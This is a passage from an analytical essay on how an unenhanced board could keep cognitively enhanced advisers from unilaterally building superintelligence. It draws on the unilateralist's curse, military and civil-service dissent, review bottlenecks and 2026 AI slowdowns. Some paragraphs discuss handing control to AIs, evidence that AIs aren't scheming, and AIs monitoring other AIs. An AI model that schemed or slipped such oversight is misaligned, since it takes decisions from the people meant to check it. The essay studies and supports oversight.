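The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example of a conscientious scientist who faced this problem. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and co-authors, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. An adviser who bypassed the board because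 they feared a competitor would be relying on the same kind of estimate of a rival's threat.

### Three remedies, and why an adviser might reject them

Bostrom and colleagues first suggest that the people involved share their evidence and reasoning. This may resolve the disagreement, but people often disagree even after a full discussion, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act.

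Their second remedy comes from auctions, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what the prize is probably worth if everyone else values it less than she does. An adviser can likewise ask, without talking to anyone, what she should believe if she is the only one of the twenty who wants to act. In one of their examples, the threshold for acting rises quickly with the size of the group. In a group of two, each person should act only if she estimates the benefit at more than about half a typical error, and in a group of four, only if she estimates it at more than a whole typical error.

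The third remedy in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is a rule about behaviour, summed up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The adviser may still believe the plan is good, but she leaves the decision to an agreed procedure. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, since only one person's error could then cause action. The paper prefers existing laws and institutions where these work, or a majority vote. It gives the example of a large group of biologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research.

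A confident adviser might find the second remedy unconvincing. Suppose good and bad plans are equally common, errors are independent, and she and her colleagues are each right 90% of the time. If two colleagues think she is wrong, the odds are 9 to 1 that they are right. But if she believes she is right 99% of the time, she will think the odds are slightly in her favour. Each of the twenty could reason this way.

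When the adviser disagrees with the board, she may even be correct that she is probably right. The nine members have heard the same arguments, so their unanimous refusal is worth fewer than nine independent opinions. If it counts as two, then with the accuracies used earlier, 95% for an adviser and 65% for an unenhanced person, the odds are about 5.5 to 1 that she is right. If the other nineteen advisers agree with her about approach A but are respecting the board's decision, their restraint is no evidence against A.

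So only the third remedy gives her a reason to obey the board while she still thinks it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people with many different moral theories could accept such a rule, for example because everyone does better if everyone follows it. She might object that the rule suits people of similar ability. Benson-Tilsen worries that extremely intelligent people, used to being the cleverest around, could become overconfident about when they may break norms. Value drift would make the problem worse, since the model assumes that people all want the common good and disagree only about how to achieve it.

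She has a better argument from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They also concede that, under their rule, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, because most of the others with access presumably opposed a leak. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider vote, including the public, might have favoured him, and that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises their concession.

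Ellsberg's leak gave people information so that they could decide for themselves. An adviser who secretly started a superintelligence would make an irreversible decision for them. So Ellsberg's example supports public dissent, and perhaps some leaks, much better than it supports acting alone.

### Soldiers, officials and one Soviet officer

Elected civilians routinely give orders to soldiers who know more about war and have the weapons to disobey. In *Armed Servants*, Feaver (2005) argues that soldiers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them if they disobey. In his terms, soldiers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they do what they prefer themselves. They can shirk without being lazy or staging a coup, for example by leaking a plan they dislike or carrying out an order slowly.

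Punishment would deter an adviser only if she expected to lose more from it than she would gain by disobeying. If she values her job at 100 and has a 30% chance of being caught and dismissed, she will obey as long as disobedience is worth less than 30 to her. That threat might deter an adviser who wants credit for approach A, but it won't deter one who believes the board is about to let billions of people die, because her career is trivial by comparison. If the project chose its advisers for their altruism, such threats would hardly affect them. The chance of being caught would probably also fall as the gap in ability between the advisers and the board grew.

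The military comparison still offers some encouragement. Despite many disputes, American civilians have long kept control over people with far more expertise in fighting. According to Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, Feaver found that civilians kept control during the Cold War while habitually interfering in military matters. This contradicts the political scientist Samuel Huntington's argument that control works best when civilians leave military matters to the professionals. A board might likewise question its advisers' research choices without losing their cooperation.

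Norms matter as well as monitoring. *Principled Agents* (2017) adds the culture of each armed service to the theory. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes Feaver's summary of democratic theory, that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". Officers sometimes call this the civilians' right to be wrong. But officers learn the norm from their first day in a very old institution, while the advisers would belong to a new one. A board that wrongly approved a superintelligence also could not correct its mistake later, as civilians who lose a war usually can.

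Civil servants disobey more quietly. Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) studies what she calls guerrilla government, in which career officials work against their superiors' wishes while staying in their jobs. A group of wildlife officials in Nevada worked behind the scenes with environmental groups and journalists to get water for drying wetlands. A forest supervisor in Indiana helped outsiders sue his own agency over off-road vehicles. Many readers will sympathise with both, but O'Leary warns that such officials can be wrong and that their superiors may not find out what they are doing. Her cases show that people with technical knowledge and strong convictions can resist for years without leaving. She selected the cases because they involved dissent, so they can't show how common it is.

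The best-known case in which departing from procedure seems to have been right is that of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre. On 26 September 1983, the centre's computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

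Judging the alarm was part of Petrov's job, so it is debatable whether he disobeyed at all. But he gave his superiors his own conclusion when procedure called for him to pass on the warning, which would count as selective reporting in an adviser. If he had been wrong, ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later, whereas passing on a false warning might have led to a nuclear war. An adviser who refused to help switch on a system she thought dangerous would resemble Petrov much more closely than one who switched it on against the board's wishes.

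### Giving advisers an alternative to disobedience

The project could let advisers refuse work they think is dangerous and publish dissents, after a security check, without losing their jobs. O'Leary similarly recommends that managers welcome candid debate and give staff several channels for dissent. An adviser who had a fair chance of being heard would have less reason to leak or work slowly. But if the board published twenty dissents and changed nothing, she might decide the channel existed only to keep her quiet.

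A right of appeal to a second unenhanced body would give an adviser more recourse, though it could also make errors more likely. Suppose each body wrongly refuses 30% of sound plans and wrongly approves 20% of unsound ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Sound plans refused | Unsound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One board, no appeal | 30% | 20% |
| Advisers may appeal against a refusal | 9% | 36% |
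| Advisers may appeal against an approval | 51% | 4% |

The last two rows assume that somebody always appeals. For an irreversible step, the project should probably make it easy to appeal against an approval and hard to appeal against a refusal. An adviser who shared Petrov's fears would then have a legitimate way to pause the plan for a second review. The adviser who wanted to build approach A would get less help, and she might reasonably complain that the rule ignored the danger from competitors.

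Another safeguard is to choose people who keep their word. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* recommends looking for people who have kept difficult promises that required sacrifice, when they expected no reward. The commenter thinks general kindness is less reliable, because a kind person who became much more intelligent might come to care more about new beings she could create than about people who already exist. Overruling the board might then be consistent with her kindness, but it would still break her promise. The commenter compares keeping that promise to staying committed to a partner while both people change, except that only the enhanced person changes, and she has to keep caring about people who can no longer be her intellectual equals.

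The essay's author liked the idea but had no systematic way to select for the trait. A past record is also limited evidence. Very few people have ever had to keep a promise that they believed would cause a catastrophe, and someone who breaks one in seven promises that are hard to keep would still have about a 5% chance of keeping twenty in a row. Even if each of twenty advisers had a 95% chance of keeping her promise, and their chances were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would break it.

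The project should therefore not rely on promises alone, and should keep advisers away from the means of acting. Advisers could design a system without having the passwords, computers or staff needed to run it. Requiring two advisers to agree would help little if one who wanted to act could look for a partner among all the others. If each of the twenty advisers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly wanting to act, there would be a 61% chance that at least two did. Requiring the agreement of an unenhanced official instead would be better, although the advisers might be able to persuade or deceive that official.

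### When advisers outgrow the people who regulate them

All these safeguards require someone to notice when an adviser breaks the rules. Benson-Tilsen lists undetected lies among the possible harms, along with difficulty punishing very intelligent people who behave badly. He adds that such people might judge society by higher standards and conclude that it wasn't sane or good enough to be left alone. An adviser who saw the board as another example of society's failure would feel little loyalty to it.

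He also suggests that control could fail suddenly. Enhancement would probably speed up AI research more than it sped up regulation, which depends on slow work such as negotiating laws and persuading the public. At some point researchers might be able to continue dangerous work faster than regulators could stop it. He compares this to tax evasion and film piracy.

Unenhanced officials might still be able to enforce physical limits after they can no longer understand the research. Benson-Tilsen points out that a large data centre needs chips and energy and gives off heat, all of which inspectors can detect without following the researchers' arguments. As long as building a superintelligence required such a centre, officials could control it and cut its power. But researchers can do theoretical work on ordinary computers and in conversation, where it is hard to detect or even define. If an adviser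 found a method that needed no data centre, she could act without anyone's approval, and she might be the only person who knew that she could.

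## Can ratification keep pace with a fast AI transition?

An adviser has less reason to bypass the board if the board can decide in time. Whether it can depends largely on what everyone else is doing. A three-month review does little more than delay the project during an enforced international halt, but during a race a competitor might use that time to build a dangerous system first.

Suppose the annual chance of disaster is 1% in a halt, from the halt breaking down, and 20% in a race, from a competitor causing one. A three-month review then adds about 0.25 percentage points of risk in the halt and about 5.4 in the race. The review is worth having if it lowers the risk from the project's own plan by more than the delay adds. Many red teams could probably achieve that in the halt, but only a very good one could in the race.

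### Would the advisers arrive in time?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing researchers only during a halt to AI development, and they write on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It that the plan can't run alongside that development. They argue that even enhanced researchers well beyond Einstein probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence quickly under the pressure of an arms race. The plan needs many of them, with years or decades to work. They reject the idea that enhanced researchers could beat the AI industry to superintelligence six years from now.

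Enhancing embryos takes even longer. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* objects that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If AI that matches or exceeds human thinking arrives within 15 years, the child will still be too young to contribute.

Benson-Tilsen thinks no one should be more than 80% confident that such AI will arrive within 15 years. If it is coming soon, he thinks the main hope is a pause, but people would still need a way to make the world safe in the long run. He estimates that getting that solution in 40 years instead of 50 would lower existential risk by roughly a percentage point, even if AI is more likely than not to arrive within 15 years.

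A rough calculation shows that this estimate depends on how likely such AI is to arrive each year. If the chance is 5% in each year until it arrives, it will probably arrive within 14 years, but there is still a 5.2% chance that it arrives between years 40 and 50, when the earlier solution would help. With a yearly chance of 10%, this falls to about 1%, and with 20%, to about 0.01%. These figures also assume that enhancement would prevent the disaster. The commenter finds the argument partly convincing, but points out that it is much weaker if AI arrives soon.

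The argument supports investing in enhancement, but it gives little reason to expect enhanced advisers during a race that has already begun. They would be available only if a method for enhancing adults worked unexpectedly well, or if the race lasted long enough for enhanced children to grow up.

Evidence from late 2026 makes a long wait look risky. Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

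Progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to conceptual research. Amodei wrote in November that AI could not yet build its own successor without human help, though it might be able to soon.

Institutions might not speed up with the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. A board of nine could act faster than a parliament, but it would still fall behind if its advisers sped up and it didn't.

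### How much approval slows research

Suppose the advisers' work takes 90 days of a 100-day research cycle and the board's approval takes the other 10. If the advisers become ten times faster, their work takes 9 days and the cycle takes 19, so the whole process is only 5.3 times faster. The cycle can't take less than 10 days, however fast the advisers become. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law.

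The board could instead approve only irreversible steps. If one cycle in ten contains such a step, approval takes an average of one day per cycle. The table compares each speed with the original 100-day cycle.

| Speed of the advisers' work | Approval in every cycle | Approval in one cycle in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 days | 91 days (1.1 times as fast) |
| 10 times faster | 19 days (5.3 times) | 10 days (10 times) |
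| 100 times faster | 10.9 days (9.2 times) | 1.9 days (53 times) |
| No limit | 10 days (10 times) | 1 day (100 times) |

Enhanced people would still need sleep and would read and talk at roughly human speed, so a hundredfold increase would have to come from AI systems working for them. The project could therefore keep the board from falling too far behind by limiting how much research the advisers delegated to AI.

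The table assumes that the advisers do nothing while they wait. In practice they would probably start other projects, and then the number of plans the board can handle matters more than how long each one takes. Suppose they run ten projects at once. At the original speed, ten approvals of 10 days each already fill the board's 100 days. If the advisers become ten times faster, the board still approves only one plan every 10 days, so the ten projects together move no faster. The board would be under pressure to give each plan less time or to approve some unread.

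### What overloaded reviewers do

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company in a similar position. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Because developers had started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

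The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. On their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
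| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the number that nobody commented on grew fourfold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and they don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company was unusually enthusiastic about it.

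Studies of open-source software suggest the problem is wider than one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that publish AI code. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for who contributed the code, so it may come from a few very active users. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% even before such agents were in use, so AI doesn't fully explain why it is so low. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

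An overloaded board might likewise keep voting but stop asking questions. The software company's stable quality is only slightly reassuring, because its reviewers could read the code and undo a bad change. The board often would not be able to follow its advisers' reasoning, and it could not undo the release of a superintelligence.

### Should the faster party decide?

If the deciders can't keep up, they could give the decisions to someone who can. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving them to AI systems. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could also decide faster. Rapid technological progress would require many difficult decisions in quick succession, and countering some threats might require faster decisions than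 any human could make.

Time pressure does seem to favour the more capable party. Given three months, the board can hold hearings, commission a red team and wait for trial results, but in a day it can use only what its members already understand. Suppose the board would be right 85% of the time and an enhanced adviser 95% with three months to decide, but 60% and 90% with one day. Leaving the decision to the board would then raise the error rate by 10 percentage points with three months and by 30 with one day.

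The argument is weaker for enhanced people than for AIs. Like unenhanced people, they couldn't decide in milliseconds, so they would be too slow for the fastest threats. Bentham's Bulldog also expects developers to build virtue into AI systems, but nobody would design an enhanced person's character to the same extent.

A more general reply is that mistakes are hardest to undo during a fast transition. Suppose a mistake takes 60 days to become visible. At the original speed, the advisers won't have finished another cycle of research by then. If they work 100 times faster without stopping for approval, they will have completed 66 cycles, many of which may depend on the mistake. Greater ability makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help if the adviser is pursuing the wrong goal.

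Bentham's Bulldog would give AIs control only if their preferences are stable, they have made good decisions when little was at stake, such as while running a company, and there is strong evidence that they aren't scheming. Even then, people should first spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs. Meeting these conditions takes time, and a project that hasn't met them before a crisis can't use the crisis as a reason to skip them. A project with quiet years ahead could use them to test its advisers on decisions where mistakes would do little harm.

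People at AI companies also disagree about giving control to AI. *Being Against Handoverism*, a newsletter essay from December 2026, quotes researchers on both sides. One of them, Boaz Barak, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor other AI systems. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set one. The essay argues that the only stable alternative to handing over control is not to build superintelligent AI.

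### Can anyone buy more time?

AI companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

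In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates how much delay these measures would cause. He projects that a 60-to-90-day wait after every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would postpone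 dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts.

The training delay gains so little time partly because other research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, but didn't stop its smaller-scale internal research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that outsiders can't verify the delay, because Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence of when training was due to start.

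Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

So companies can delay by weeks when they choose to, but this is weak evidence that anyone could delay by decades. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He had argued in September that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them to work on alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. That is much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably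 require an international agreement.

A few weeks could make a difference to ratification. If the law made every company wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, a board could review the model in that time without falling behind competitors that obeyed the law. But raising a generation of enhanced advisers would take about 170 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay.

### Faster ways to approve

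A board that can't slow its competitors could try to approve plans faster. It might authorise some work in advance, for example by letting the advisers run any trial below a certain size on isolated computers for the next six months. He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies decide beforehand which software changes can go ahead without human review.

The board should limit the system's total growth as well as its growth at each step. If each trial can be up to 10% larger than the last, the system could be nearly 11 times its original size after 25 trials. At 90 days of work per trial, this would take about six years, but advisers working 100 times faster could do it in about 23 days. The board could also make its permission end automatically if a trial's result fell outside the range the advisers had predicted, since a surprise would suggest that they understood the system less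 well than they thought.

Another option is to let a plan go ahead unless the board refuses it by a deadline. In the United States, a company can usually start testing a new drug in people 30 days after submitting its plans to the FDA, unless the agency objects. This suits drug trials because the agency has expert staff and can stop a trial later. Many British regulations stay in force unless Parliament rejects them within a set period, usually 40 days. Parliament almost never rejects one, though most are routine.

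If plans took effect unless the board objected by a deadline, an overloaded board would let some through unread. A board that can examine five plans a month but receives twenty would let fifteen go ahead this way. An adviser with a weak plan could improve its chances by submitting it in a busy month. If the board's silence counted as refusal, those fifteen plans would wait. Deadlines therefore seem reasonable for small trials that the board can stop, but not for releasing a powerful system.

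Emergency powers could let advisers act immediately and seek approval afterwards. The US War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president who sends forces into hostilities 60 days to get authorisation from Congress, with up to 30 more to withdraw them. In 2011, the Obama administration continued its military operations in Libya beyond 60 days without authorisation, arguing that they didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law. Advisers might similarly interpret the limits on their emergency powers in their own favour, and the board would find it harder than Congress did to argue with them about a technical term.

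An expiry date also can't reverse what advisers have already done. If they worked 100 times faster, they could complete 33 research cycles in a 30-day emergency, or release a system on the first day. It would be safer to limit emergency powers to actions that keep options open, such as shutting down a trial, disconnecting a system or postponing a release. A single adviser could be allowed to do any of these immediately, with the board deciding within a few days whether to continue. Disconnecting a system could still be dangerous if the project relied on it to defend against a competitor's AI, so the board should decide beforehand which systems an adviser may switch off alone.
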